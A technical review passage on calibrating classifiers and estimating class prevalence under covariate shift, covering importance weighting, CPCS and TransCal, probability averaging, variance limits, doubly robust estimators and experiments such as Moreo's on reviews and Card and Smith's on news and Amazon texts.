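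### When is there a guarantee?

The clearest guarantee comes from Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*. They sort n labelled source cases into B bins by score and use the weighted share of positives in each bin as the new score. Suppose that the density ratio is known exactly and always lies between two positive numbers L and U. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the new score in every bin is within

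c (U/L)² √(B ln(6B/α) / 2n)

of the true target rate, where c is a fixed constant. The bins must hold similar numbers of source cases, and n must be large enough. The guarantee is "distribution-free" because it assumes nothing else about the populations or the classifier.

The ratio is rarely known exactly, but it can be when researchers designed the source sample, for instance by including older patients at three times their normal rate. The factor (U/L)² is also a worst case. It equals 49 in the three-type example, so under the bound we would need about 2,400 times as many labels as we would without a shift, whereas the effective sample size suggests that about 1.45 times as many are enough. Requiring L to be positive is stricter than requiring overlap, because it also rules out a source that contains kinds of case the target lacks.

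Gupta and colleagues prove a weaker result when the ratio is estimated. Weighted binning becomes calibrated in the limit if the largest error in the estimate, over all possible features, shrinks to zero as the unlabelled samples grow. The result doesn't give a rate or establish whether a particular estimator meets this condition. They think it is right that the assumptions fall on estimating the ratio.

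Gupta and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the ratio is unknown and could be anything. An invented example shows why. Suppose the only feature is a very long identity number, and half of all numbers belong to positives, with no pattern to which ones. All numbers are equally common in the source. In one possible target they are also equally common, so the rate of positives is 0.5. In another, each number belonging to a positive is three times as common as each number belonging to a negative, so the rate is 0.75. No realistic sample contains the same number twice, so unlabelled data from the two targets look alike, and the source labels give no information about numbers outside the source sample. Any method must therefore treat both targets the same way and be wrong about at least one.

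The problem in this example is the lack of any link between one number and the next, not large weights, since the density ratio always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a target average cannot be estimated efficiently from source data without further assumptions. Some regularity is necessary, either in the quantity to be averaged, which here is η, or in the two distributions. For example, it would be enough if similar cases had similar chances of being positive.

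Gupta and colleagues also ran a simulation with three features. They could compute the true ratio, but estimated it from 2,000 unlabelled cases from each population. Their classifier, a random forest, averages many decision trees. Its calibration error on the target was 0.023 before recalibration, 0.047 after ordinary recalibration on 7,840 source labels, and 0.017 after weighted recalibration. By the formula above, those labels gave an effective sample of about 3,300. The ratio ranged from 0 to 8, which violated the theorem's condition on L, but weighting still helped. A variant that estimated each bin's share of the target by counting unlabelled cases instead of adding up weights had an error of about 0.05, no better than ordinary recalibration. The simulation is only a proof of concept, with a smooth ratio and few features.

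These guarantees apply to binning. Gupta and colleagues prove that a method that always maps different scores to different values cannot have a distribution-free guarantee, even without a shift. This rules out such a guarantee for temperature scaling and for Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to labels using a slope and an intercept.

### CPCS and TransCal

Two methods from 2020 have become standard points of comparison, and both combine importance weights with temperature scaling. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, introduced the first, which later papers call CPCS. Since they cannot calculate the calibration error on the target, they minimise an upper bound on it. For two classes and up to a constant factor, the bound is

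E_P[(s(X) − Y)² (ŵ(X) + ½)] + (1 + U)⁴ × (the discriminator's excess error),

where ŵ is the estimated ratio, U is its largest allowed value, and the excess error is how much larger the discriminator's mean squared error is than the smallest possible.

The first term introduces a bias even when the weights are exact, because the extra ½ mixes some of the unweighted source loss into the target loss. In the three-type example, minimising the bound with no restriction on the merged group's score would give that group 0.50 instead of 0.55. In the second term, the factor (1 + U)⁴ amplifies errors in the discriminator. It is about 57 in the example, where the largest weight is 1.75, and 14,641 when the largest weight is 10. Much of this amplification reflects the worst case, but a small error in the discriminator can still produce a large error in a weight. For example, a case with a 1% chance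 of coming from the source should have a weight of 99, but a discriminator that puts the chance at 0.5% gives it a weight of 199.

Park and colleagues also train a network to transform the features so that source and target cases are hard to tell apart, which keeps the weights small. Pampari and Ermon also use such features. This reduces variance but can remove the correction. The coarse score, for example, is a transformation that has the same distribution in both populations, so every weight is 1 and nothing is corrected. Even when covariate shift holds for the original features, it may not hold for the transformed ones.

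Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) proposed the second method, TransCal, in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*. They studied networks adapted to a target population using unlabelled images, and found that on 12 transfer tasks the more accurate adaptation methods also had larger calibration errors. TransCal chooses the temperature that minimises a weighted expected calibration error. Wang and colleagues preferred this to the squared error used in CPCS, which they say mixes calibration with accuracy.

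That objection is weak for a binary classifier. Temperature scaling maps different scores to different values, so it doesn't change which cases share a score. Sharpness and label variance therefore stay the same, and the temperature can change the squared error only through miscalibration. Sampling noise also biases the weighted calibration error, even when the density ratio is known, because the expected calibration error takes absolute values after averaging within bins. Wang and colleagues describe the weighted error as unbiased in that case, but the proof above applies to losses averaged over individual cases.

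TransCal uses a further learned parameter to limit the bias from badly estimated weights. Wang and colleagues bound this bias with the same fourth-power factor as in CPCS. TransCal also reduces the variance with control variates, which are quantities with a known mean. Their chance deviations from that mean help to correct the deviations in the estimate.

Neither method can correct the coarse score, however accurate the weights are. For two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same positive number, so a score below 0.5 stays below 0.5 and 0.4 can't be raised to 0.55. Even with exact weights and unlimited data, the best temperature lowers the target's calibration error only from 0.12 to 0.11, and it does this by moving type C away from its correct score of 0.9. Weighted Platt scaling would fix both scores because it also fits an intercept. A single temperature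 is more useful when a classifier is overconfident at every score.

### Newer alternatives

Recent work criticises importance weighting and proposes alternatives. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) observes that networks usually remain more accurate on the source than on the target, even after adaptation. If weighted source data overstate the target accuracy, they hide overconfidence and lead to the wrong temperature. With exact weights, held-out source data and true covariate shift, the weighted source accuracy would equal the target accuracy, so a gap between them points to bad weights, poor overlap or a change in P(Y | X). The second criticism is that target data are used only to train the discriminator, while the calibration itself uses only source cases.

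*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses a training penalty instead of weights. The penalty applies to any difference between the two populations in the mean of η at each score. Calibration carries over exactly when these means are equal, which is equivalent to the zero covariance of the previous section. For the coarse score the means are 0.4 and 0.55, so training would push the network to give A and B different scores. Unlike recalibration, this could reduce the grouping error.

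η is unknown, so Dong and colleagues estimate it by training a second output layer on the source labels. An exact estimate would make the rest of the method unnecessary, because η itself is calibrated on both populations. If the estimate is poor for cases that are rare in the source, the penalty compares the wrong means. Density ratios no longer appear in the calculation, but the lack of source labels where the target has many cases is still a problem. The sample-size guarantee depends on the number of source and target cases in each bin and has no term for errors in the estimate of η. The method can still be useful, since these errors may cancel within a bin. Dong and colleagues report that the method works on simulated and real data.

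In image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, *DA-Cal* (2026) argues that using one temperature for all images is unrealistic when source and target differ greatly. Adaptation methods in this field often use one network's predictions on target images as labels, called pseudo-labels, to train another network. Pseudo-labels make direct use of the target data, but where the first network is confidently wrong, they train the second to repeat its mistakes.

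### A test on reviews

Moreo compared several calibration methods on the task of classifying reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from IMDb (long film reviews by ordinary users), Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews by professional critics) and Yelp (reviews of businesses). Each collection served as source with each of the others as target, which gave six pairs. For every pair, Moreo trained classifiers on three language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each of these 18 settings had 100 test samples of 250 reviews, ranging from source reviews only to target reviews only.

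Moreo compared four published methods, CPCS, TransCal, LasCal and Head2Tail, with a baseline of ordinary Platt scaling, fitted on source labels without any correction for the shift. LasCal assumes label shift, and in Moreo's view Head2Tail does too. TransCal had the best average rank of the four, but none of them ranked above Platt scaling. The exception was with Yelp as the source, where CPCS, TransCal and Head2Tail consistently beat Platt scaling with all three language models.

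Moreo suggests that the shift was largest here because Yelp reviews are about businesses and the others are about films. The topics differ just as much when Yelp is the target, but Yelp reviews were the easiest to classify, which may have offset the effect of the shift.

The design also favoured the baseline in some respects. The share of target reviews rose evenly from 0 to 100%, so many samples contained little shift, and with no shift ordinary Platt scaling is a sound choice that weighting can only make noisier. TransCal's error stayed fairly stable as the share rose, as one would hope of a correction, but CPCS was very unstable. Each method had only 250 unlabelled reviews to learn about the new population from. Gupta and colleagues used 2,000 for a problem with just three features, and a review is far more complex. Finally, Platt scaling has an intercept, which the temperature scaling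 in CPCS and TransCal lacks.

Overlap between the collections is also doubtful. A discriminator could easily separate film reviews from business reviews by their vocabulary, which would give most source reviews a weight near zero and a few a very large one. Surprisingly, weighting still helped most when Yelp was the source. Head2Tail helped there too, even though every collection had equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the gain from weighting may have come partly from lower confidence in general rather than from accurate weights.

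Sampling noise also makes the comparison less reliable. Moreo measured calibration by averaging squared gaps over 15 bins, with only 250 reviews per sample. Even perfectly calibrated scores would have an average error of about 0.01 on this measure if they were spread evenly over the bins, and many of the reported averages are no larger than that.

Mixing collections might not produce covariate shift. Moreo considers whether the simulation failed and concludes that it did not, because Platt scaling did worse where the topics differed most and errors generally grew with the share of target reviews. These results are good evidence of a shift, but P(Y | X) could also have changed, in which case the shift would not be purely covariate. P(Y | X) probably did not change for reviews with a clear opinion, since a very favourable review would be positive on any website.

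For lukewarm reviews, though, the chance of being positive depends on how three-star reviews are labelled or whether they are removed. Moreo removed Yelp reviews with three stars and counted four or five stars as positive. Suppose that people who write a certain lukewarm text give two stars 20% of the time, three stars 50% of the time and four stars 30% of the time. With the three-star reviews removed, the text has a 60% chance of being positive. In a collection where three stars counted as negative, it would have a 30% chance.

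Balancing the classes can have a similar effect. If 80% of a collection's reviews were originally positive, and someone discarded positives at random until the classes were equal, a text that had a 50% chance of being positive would then have a 20% chance. In a collection that was balanced from the start, the chance would stay at 50%. Such changes mainly affect ambiguous texts, for which calibration matters most, and weighting by features cannot correct for them.

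The experiment is therefore better evidence about practice than about the theory of importance weighting. When there are a few hundred unlabelled cases and the kind of shift is uncertain, CPCS and TransCal are not safe replacements for ordinary recalibration. The two methods that did best on the mixed reviews used no density ratios. One averages the classifier's scores within ranges of the score, and the other, DoC, was designed to predict a classifier's accuracy from changes in its average confidence. TransCal did much better when Moreo used its scores to estimate prevalence.

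## When does averaging predicted probabilities give the right prevalence?

The simplest way to estimate the prevalence of a target population from a classifier is to average its scores over the target cases. The literature calls this probabilistic classify and count (PCC). If the scores equal the true chances η(x), the method is exactly right under covariate shift with overlap:

Q(Y = 1) = E_Q[Q(Y = 1 | X)] = E_Q[η(X)],

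where E_Q is a mean over the target. The first step is the law of total probability, by which the prevalence of a population is the average of its members' chances of being positive. The second step uses covariate shift to replace each target chance with the source chance, and overlap ensures that there is a source chance for every kind of target case. No density ratio is needed, because the target cases already come in the target's proportions. Apart from sampling error in a finite target sample, nothing else can go wrong. In the three-type example, the average is

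0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.62,

which is the true prevalence.

The coarse score is 0.4 for types A and B and 0.9 for type C, so its average in the target is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50, which equals the source prevalence. Although the score is perfectly calibrated on the source, its average reflects none of the 12-percentage-point increase in prevalence, because each of its two values is as common in the target as in the source.

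Tasche calls the method straightforward in theory but warns that, in practice, the estimates of η may be poorly calibrated or most target cases may lie where the source has little data. A formula for the error shows how these two problems interact.

### The error of an average

For any score s, the amount by which the average falls short of the true prevalence is

Q(Y = 1) − E_Q[s] = E_Q[η − s] = E_P[w(η − s)].

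The density ratio w averages 1 over the source, so the error splits into two parts:

E_P[w(η − s)] = E_P[η − s] + Cov_P(w, η − s).

The first part is the bias on the source, which is the gap between the source prevalence and the mean source score. Anyone with labelled source data can measure and remove this gap. Platt scaling removes it automatically on the data used to fit it, because a logistic curve with an intercept reproduces the overall share of positives. The second part depends on the shift. It is positive when the shift makes cases whose scores are too low more common, and negative when it makes cases whose scores are too high more common.

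For a score with no bias on the source, only the covariance remains, and it can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

|error| ≤ √(Var_P(w) × E_P[(η − s)²]).

Var_P(w) measures how unevenly the shift changes the frequencies of different cases. It is zero if nothing has changed, and we can estimate it from unlabelled data alone. It equals E_P[w²] − 1, so the shifts that most reduce the effective number of labels for importance weighting can also cause the largest errors in a plain average. E_P[(η − s)²] is the mean squared gap between the score and the true probability on the source. It consists of the miscalibration and the grouping error, so for a source-calibrated score it is the grouping error alone. This factor is much harder to estimate because we don't observe η.

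In the three-type example, Var_P(w) is 0.45 and the grouping error of the coarse score is 0.032, so the bound is √(0.45 × 0.032) = 0.12. This equals the error found above because the density ratio's deviation from its mean is proportional to the score's error. The score is 0.2 too high for A, 0.2 too low for B and right for C, while the density ratio is 0.75 below its mean for A, 0.75 above it for B and equal to it for C.

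A larger shift can leave the average score correct. For the earlier target with 25% A, 25% B and 50% C, Var_P(w) rises to 0.56, but the coarse score still has the right average because A and B remain equally common. A tiny grouping error can also accompany a large error in the average. In the earlier example, one group made up 1% of the source cases with a score of 0.5 but half of the target cases with that score. If every case has that score, the grouping error is only 0.0016, but Var_P(w) is about 24 and the average is 20 percentage points too low.

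Since η(x) is the mean label among cases with features x, the error also equals E_P[w(Y − s)], which we can estimate from source labels and density ratios. For the 1,000 source cases in the earlier table, the weighted labels sum to 620 and the weighted scores to 500, so the error is 120/1,000, or 0.12. Adding this to the plain average gives the right prevalence, but it brings back the noise of importance weighting and the risk of getting the weights wrong.

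### Errors that cancel

If a classifier is calibrated on the target, its average score equals the prevalence there, but a badly calibrated classifier can also have the right average. Suppose a target has two equally common groups, whose members have a 20% and an 80% chance of being positive. A classifier gives the first group a score of 0.8 and the second a score of 0.2. It ranks the groups backwards, and its expected calibration error is 0.6. Its average score is still 0.5, the true prevalence, because the two errors cancel.

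This cancellation depends on the mix of groups. If the first group grows to three quarters of the population, the prevalence falls to 0.35 but the average score rises to 0.65. An accurate estimate in one population is therefore little evidence that the estimate will be accurate in the next, unless the scores are close to η or the new shift preserves the balance of errors.

The expected calibration error on the target is an upper bound on the error of the average predicted probability. Both average the gaps between score and rate, but the calibration error uses their absolute values, so positive and negative gaps cannot cancel. For the coarse score both errors are 0.12, because its only error on the target is in one direction.

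### Perfect calibrators, prevalence estimators and accuracy predictors

Moreo proves that calibration and prevalence estimation are equivalent in a stronger sense, and that predicting a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to both. The proofs use oracles, which are hypothetical procedures that are always right. A perfect calibrator takes a classifier and an unlabelled set of cases, and returns scores calibrated on that set. A perfect prevalence estimator takes an unlabelled set and returns its share of positives. A perfect accuracy predictor takes a classifier and an unlabelled set, and returns the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly. Any one of these oracles can be used to construct the other two.

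To get prevalence from a calibrator, average the calibrated scores. Let N be the number of cases in the set, n_v the number with calibrated score v, and k_v the number of positives among them. Calibration means that k_v = v n_v for every v. The mean score is therefore

(1/N) Σ v n_v = (1/N) Σ k_v,

which is the total number of positives divided by the number of cases.

The reverse construction starts with an accurate prevalence estimator. We group the cases by their original score, use the estimator to find the share of positives in each group, and make that share the group's new score. The new scores are calibrated because each one equals its group's share of positives, and this remains true when groups with the same new score are combined.

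Getting prevalence from an accuracy predictor takes two queries, one on the cases the classifier calls positive and one on the cases it calls negative. The share of actual positives equals the accuracy in the first group and one minus the accuracy in the second. With the coarse score and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier calls only type C positive. Its accuracy in the target is 0.9 on the fifth of cases it calls positive and 0.45 on the rest, so the prevalence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.62.

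A calibrator can also predict accuracy. It rescores the predicted positives and the predicted negatives separately. The predicted accuracy is then the average, over all items, of the new score for predicted positives and one minus the new score for predicted negatives. Chaining these constructions gives the remaining two, which turn a prevalence estimator into an accuracy predictor and an accuracy predictor into a calibrator.

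Most of these constructions rely on an oracle that gives the right prevalence on subsets as well as on the whole population. The classifier that ranked two groups backwards had the right average overall, but it would give the wrong prevalence for each group, so it could not serve as the oracle in the second construction. Knowing a classifier's overall accuracy and its share of predicted positives is not enough either. In the coarse example, where the accuracy is 0.54, those two numbers alone would allow any prevalence from 0.26 to 0.66.

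An oracle that gives the right prevalence on every finite set must also be right on a set of one case, where the prevalence is that case's label, so it is also a perfect classifier. The proofs are sound, but they give no reason to think that any of the three oracles can exist. Two targets can have identical features and different labels, so some assumption about the shift has to rule out one of them. Even under covariate shift, the features determine only the probability of each label, unless every probability is 0 or 1.

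A method that does well at one task may do poorly at another. In Moreo's tests on mixed collections of reviews, averaging the scores from TransCal, the weighted temperature-scaling method, gave the best estimates of prevalence, ahead of ordinary averaging and the methods designed for label shift. But TransCal was mediocre at calibration and among the worst at predicting accuracy. Moreo suggests that its scores may be right on average over a whole sample but not at each score level, with errors cancelling as described above.

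TransCal may have done well on the reviews only because its estimates stayed near 50%. The collections were balanced, so the true prevalence was close to 50% in every mixture, and always guessing 50% on samples of 250 reviews would be off by only about 2.5 points on average. A high temperature pulls every score, and therefore the average, towards 0.5. When Moreo simulated label shift on other data, with prevalences from 0 to 100%, TransCal was typically off by about 20 points and had the worst average rank of 13 methods. Always guessing 50% would have been off by 25. The review experiment can't distinguish a method that tracks prevalence from one whose estimates stay near 50%.

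### Card and Smith's experiment

*The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* (Card and Smith, 2018) is the classic test of probability averaging under covariate shift. González and colleagues cite it as one of the few quantification papers that address this kind of shift.

Card and Smith wanted to measure the content of large collections of text, such as the share of news articles that discuss a policy in economic terms. They call a label intrinsic if it exists before the text and influences it, as an author's identity does, and extrinsic if it is a reader's reaction to the text, such as an annotator's judgement that an article is about morality. If annotators see only the text and apply the same standards throughout, the probability of an extrinsic label given the text does not depend on when the text was written. A change in the share of positives must then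 come from a change in the texts, which is covariate shift. For extrinsic labels, η is the share of all annotators who would label a text positive, and their disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

The argument is persuasive for the full text, but the classifiers in the experiment used only words and short phrases. A reader can judge two articles differently even if they contain the same phrases, and the mix of such articles can change over time. Tasche proves that covariate shift still holds after the features are reduced in this way only if no information relevant to the label is lost.

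Card and Smith trained classifiers on texts from one period and estimated the share of positives in a later one. Two of their four collections, news articles and Amazon reviews, had extrinsic labels. They divided the news articles, which covered immigration, same-sex marriage and smoking, into those published before 2009 and those from 2009 to 2012, and treated each way of framing an issue as a separate task. The Amazon reviews covered five product categories and were labelled by whether readers found them helpful. For these, they trained on each year and estimated the share in the next. The other two collections, Yelp reviews and tweets, had intrinsic labels. The Yelp task was to identify which of two cities a review came from, and each tweet's label was the sentiment of an emoticon that had been removed from the text. Card and Smith trained the classifiers on either 500 labelled texts or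 a larger sample, which was 2,000 for news and 4,000 for the other collections.

The proposed method trains a logistic regression as usual, but chooses the regularisation strength by calibration error on held-out source texts instead of by classification performance. Regularisation limits how closely the model fits the details of the training data. The prevalence estimate is the average predicted probability.

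This method had the smallest average error on both extrinsic collections at both sample sizes. On the news articles with 500 labels, it was significantly better than every alternative except Platt scaling. With 2,000 labels, it was significantly better than all but two alternatives, one of which was the same average with regularisation tuned for classification. In all four collections, counting predicted positives was worse on average than assuming that the prevalence hadn't changed. With 500 labels, averaging the scores of a classifier tuned for classification was also worse on average than assuming no change. On the intrinsic collections, no method was clearly best.

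Better calibration on the source does not reduce grouping error, so the method's success suggests that, with so few labels, bias and miscalibration caused much of the error. Reweighting the source texts to resemble the target worked only moderately well. This is weak evidence against reweighting, because Card and Smith tuned the reweighted classifier for classification and did not test reweighting and calibration together.

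Card and Smith warn that every method they tested can be very inaccurate in the worst cases, and they recommend labelling some target texts whenever possible. They also ran a simulation in which the labelled texts were a random sample of the target texts and the form of the true model was known. The share of positives in the labelled sample estimated prevalence better than the average of the classifier's scores did, whatever the number of labels.

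### Later tests

Wu and Resnick (2024) used simulated data in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* to test averaging when its assumptions hold and when they fail. They generated 20,000 source and 20,000 target cases, fitted Platt scaling to at most 2,000 labelled source cases, and averaged the recalibrated scores over the target. In two of the simulations, the rate of positives at each score stayed the same. In the other two, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% under label shift.

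| What stays the same | Classifier | True target prevalence | Average recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of positives at each score | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% |
| Rate of positives at each score | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Distribution of scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% |
| Distribution of scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% |

The first two results are good, but Wu and Resnick point out that a constant rate of positives at each score is a stronger assumption than covariate shift. Under that assumption, the covariance term is zero for a source-calibrated score, so the only thing left to test is how well Platt scaling works. Skipping recalibration caused large errors even without a shift. In one source population with a prevalence of 20%, the raw scores averaged 39.7%.

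Under label shift, the average score moved in the right direction but not far enough. If a score is calibrated on the source, its covariance with the label there equals its own variance, or sharpness. That covariance also equals the label variance times the difference between the mean scores of positives and negatives, so the difference is the sharpness divided by the label variance. Label shift leaves the two class means unchanged, so the average score moves by this fraction of the change in prevalence. For the coarse score, the fraction is 0.04/0.25, or 16%. The average score from Wu and Resnick's strong classifier rose by about four fifths of the increase in prevalence, and the average from their weak one rose by about a tenth.

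An average also can't fall outside the range of the scores. Averaging the coarse score therefore gives an estimated prevalence between 0.4 and 0.9 for any population, even one made up entirely of type A, whose true prevalence is 0.2.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found a similar shrinkage in real texts. Experts had labelled sentences from news articles and party manifestos for 19 values, such as security and achievement. On 14,569 test sentences, the classifier's raw scores had an expected calibration error of 0.012, but averaging them overstated the number of positives by 14%. Each value appears in about 3% of sentences on average, so a 14% overstatement is an error of less than half a percentage point. When a class is rare, a small calibration error can therefore come with a large relative error in the prevalence.

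After Platt scaling, the total was within 1% of the correct value, consistent with Card and Smith's findings. The test was easy because the labelled sample closely resembled the test sentences. Using each value's share in the labelled sample as the estimate, with no classifier, gave a mean error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.19 for the recalibrated scores.

Comparisons between groups were much less accurate. The recalibrated averages shrank the differences between manifestos and news to about 66% of their true size, and the differences between texts from different source languages to 37%. Each group is a separate target population with its own density ratio, and errors that cancel over the whole collection may not cancel within a group. About 90% of the sentences used for recalibration came from news. Yeste and Rosso explain that if manifestos express a value more often for reasons the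 classifier can't detect, the manifestos' average score will be too low.

Some of the shrinkage between languages may come from differences in labelling. A separate team labelled each language, and the share of sentences with at least one value ranged from 30% in French and English to 86% in Hebrew. If the teams applied different standards, P(Y | X) differed between languages, and even averaging the true η for the whole collection would give the wrong prevalence for each language. Labels from each group can correct both problems. Yeste and Rosso estimated the classifier's mean error in each language from about 58 labelled documents and added it to that language's average. This reduced the mean error of the differences between languages from 1.41 to 0.94 points.

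## How precise can the estimated prevalence be?

An estimated prevalence can be wrong because of bias or sampling error. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data, such as the 12 percentage points by which the average of the coarse score underestimates the target prevalence. Sampling error is the error that varies from one draw of the samples to the next. Even an unbiased method has sampling error, and under covariate shift there is a known limit to how small it can be.

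### The variance limit

In the three-type example, the simplest unbiased method is to count. Use the source labels to estimate each type's chance of a positive, use the target cases to estimate each type's share, then multiply and add up. About n_source × P(x) of the labels fall on type x, so the estimate of η(x) has variance η(x)(1 − η(x)) / (n_source P(x)). Multiplying that estimate by the target share Q(x) multiplies its variance by Q(x)². Since w = Q/P, the sum over types is E_P[w²η(1 − η)] / n_source. The target sample may also happen to contain too many high-risk cases, which adds Var_Q(η) / n_target. The total variance is

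Var_Q(η) / n_target + E_P[w²η(1 − η)] / n_source.

Chen, Hong and Tarozzi (2008), in *Semiparametric efficiency in GMM models with auxiliary data*, proved a general theorem about missing data which implies that, in large samples, no regular estimator of the prevalence has a smaller variance than this formula gives. "Regular" rules out estimators that do well only at one population, such as one that always returns 0.62. The theorem requires independent random draws, covariate shift, and some chance that each kind of case comes from either population. It does not restrict the shape of η, so someone who knew that η followed a logistic curve, for example, could achieve a smaller variance.

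Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, derived a limit for the related problem of predicting how well a new decision rule would perform in a new population. When only one decision is possible, their limit reduces to the formula above. They allow the source to contain kinds of case that the target lacks, but require w to have an upper bound.

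Suppose there are 1,000 source labels and 10,000 target cases in the three-type example. Var_Q(η) is 0.0336, and

E_P[w²η(1 − η)] = 0.4 × 0.25² × 0.16 + 0.4 × 1.75² × 0.24 + 0.2 × 1² × 0.09 = 0.316.

The variance is 0.0336/10,000 + 0.316/1,000 = 0.00032, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.018. A 95% interval around the true prevalence of 0.62 would run from about 0.585 to 0.655.

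Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the source labels. Adding unlabelled target cases can shrink only the term Var_Q(η) / n_target, which is already about 1% of the variance. The standard error would be 0.019 with only 1,000 target cases and would still round to 0.018 with unlimited target cases. Doubling the source labels would reduce it to 0.013.

Researchers can reduce the standard error by choosing which source cases to label. Covariate shift still holds as long as that choice depends only on the cases' features. Type B accounts for 93% of the label term because it makes up most of the target and its labels are the least predictable. The same 1,000 labels would give a standard error of 0.014 if 90 went to type A, 775 to type B and 135 to type C.

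Knowing the density ratio exactly helps little. Chen and colleagues prove that it lowers the part of the limit due to the target sample, because the source features then also provide information about the target's mix, but it doesn't lower the part due to the labels. Using the known ratio naively can even make the estimate less precise. Averaging w(X)Y over the source cases gives a standard error of 0.023 with the true weights and 0.018 with weights calculated from the actual counts of each type. The calculated weights do better because they also correct for a source sample that happens to contain too many As.

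### The doubly robust estimator

With rich features, counting by type is impossible, and we need a model for η, a model for w, or both. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

estimate = mean of s(X) over the target cases + mean of ŵ(X)(Y − s(X)) over the source cases.

The second term is the correction from the previous section, a weighted mean of the residuals Y − s(X), now with estimated weights. It changes the bias of the plain average, E_P[w(s − η)], to

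E_P[w(s − η)] + E_P[ŵ(η − s)] = E_P[(w − ŵ)(s − η)].

The bias is the mean product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is exactly right. If ŵ = w, even a poor score adds no bias. If s = η, the residuals average zero for every kind of case, so they average zero under any weighting.

With the right weights, the correction moves the coarse score's average to the true 0.62. If the weights are also wrong, at 0.5 for type A and 1.5 for type B instead of 0.25 and 1.75, the correction is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.58. This estimate is still biased, but only a third as much as the plain average.

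The bound on the bias of a plain average involves Var_P(w), the mean squared gap between w and 1. The bound for the doubly robust estimator instead involves the mean squared gap between w and ŵ. The correction is therefore worth making when the estimated ratio ŵ is closer to w than a constant 1 is, which may not be the case if a few large weights are badly wrong.

Kato and colleagues prove that the estimator reaches the variance limit if both models improve with more data and the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. This holds, for example, if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), which flexible methods can achieve if the true functions are smooth enough. If one model stays wrong, the estimate can still converge to the right value, but the other model's error may shrink too slowly for the usual confidence interval to be valid.

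The proof also uses cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts and evaluates each part with models trained on the others. Otherwise, a model that had memorised its training labels would have residuals near zero, and those residuals would not correct the estimate.

*Improve Efficiency of Doubly Robust Estimator when Propensity Score is Misspecified* (2023) describes this problem as equivalent to one in causal inference, estimating the average effect of a treatment on those who received it. The untreated people correspond to the source, and the unknown is how the treated people would have fared without treatment.

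### Gold-standard and surrogate labels from different sources

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) considers a small source sample with gold-standard labels, a larger one with cheap surrogate labels, such as those from a language model, and a target sample with no labels. The mix of cases can differ across all three. The paper uses the surrogate labels to define a score and evaluates how well that score identifies true positives in the target. This requires the probability of a gold-standard positive given the features to be the same in the gold-labelled source and the target.

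One of their measures is the true positive rate, the share of positives whose score reaches a threshold. Its denominator is the target prevalence, which they estimate with the doubly robust estimator above. The numerator is harder to estimate because a small error in the learned score can move a case across the threshold. Shi and colleagues therefore add a correction based on the surrogate labels of cases within a bandwidth h of the threshold.

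The main theorem applies when the density ratios are bounded and the models improve fast enough. The error of the estimated prevalence then behaves like a sum of three independent averages, one from each sample, and follows a normal distribution. Its variance is of the order 1/n_gold + 1/(n_surrogate h) + 1/n_target, with the factor h appearing because only cases near the threshold contribute to the extra correction.

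In one set of simulations, Shi and colleagues estimated the density ratios from the data and repeated each experiment 500 times, with 4,000 gold labels, 16,000 surrogate labels and 80,000 target cases. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time, while intervals from plugging the fitted models into the formula contained it only 10% to 30% of the time. These figures are for measures of the score's performance, but the same mistake is easy to make with prevalence. In the three-type example, computing a standard error from the spread of scores over the 10,000 target cases gives 0.002 instead of 0.018, because it ignores the uncertainty in the score.

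The tests on real data are less decisive. One used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. It had 2,816 early comparisons with human preferences, 3,590 later ones with a language model's verdicts, and a target sample of 1,499 still later ones. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a random positive has a higher score than a random negative. The full method gave 0.848, with an interval from 0.814 to 0.881.

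When Shi and colleagues revealed the target's human preferences, the AUC was 0.810 or 0.812, depending on how they had fitted the score. They took this as support because all the values exceed 0.80. But both revealed values lie just below the interval, and the uncorrected estimate, about 0.797, was closer to them. The comparison isn't exact because the interval is for the ideal score that unlimited surrogate labels would give, which may perform better than the fitted one. People's preferences for given answers may also have changed over time.

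The other test used Californian census records to identify people with incomes above $50,000. Shi and colleagues created the shift by sampling according to age, so the assumption about labels held by design. With 447 gold labels and 552 surrogate labels, the uncorrected AUC was 0.707 and the fully corrected AUC was 0.866, compared with a revealed value of 0.855.

### When part of the target lies outside the source

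All of this assumes overlap. Suppose that a share ε of the target consists of kinds of case that the source lacks, and let μ be the mean of η over the rest. The prevalence among the missing kinds could be anything from 0 to 1, so the target prevalence lies between

(1 − ε)μ and (1 − ε)μ + ε.

The interval has width ε, however large the samples are. If type D is again absent from the source and makes up 5% of the target (ε = 0.05), and the other types keep their relative shares, the prevalence is between 0.589 and 0.639. Adding sampling error for 1,000 source labels widens this to roughly 0.56 to 0.67. Outside knowledge can narrow the interval. If the probability that a type D item is positive is known to be between 0.3 and 0.7, the width due to D falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

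The doubly robust estimator does not flag this problem. Its model extrapolates a score for type D, and the source has no residuals to correct that score. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, point out that when populations cover different ranges of features, such extrapolation may show up as extreme values or numerical errors, or may go undetected.

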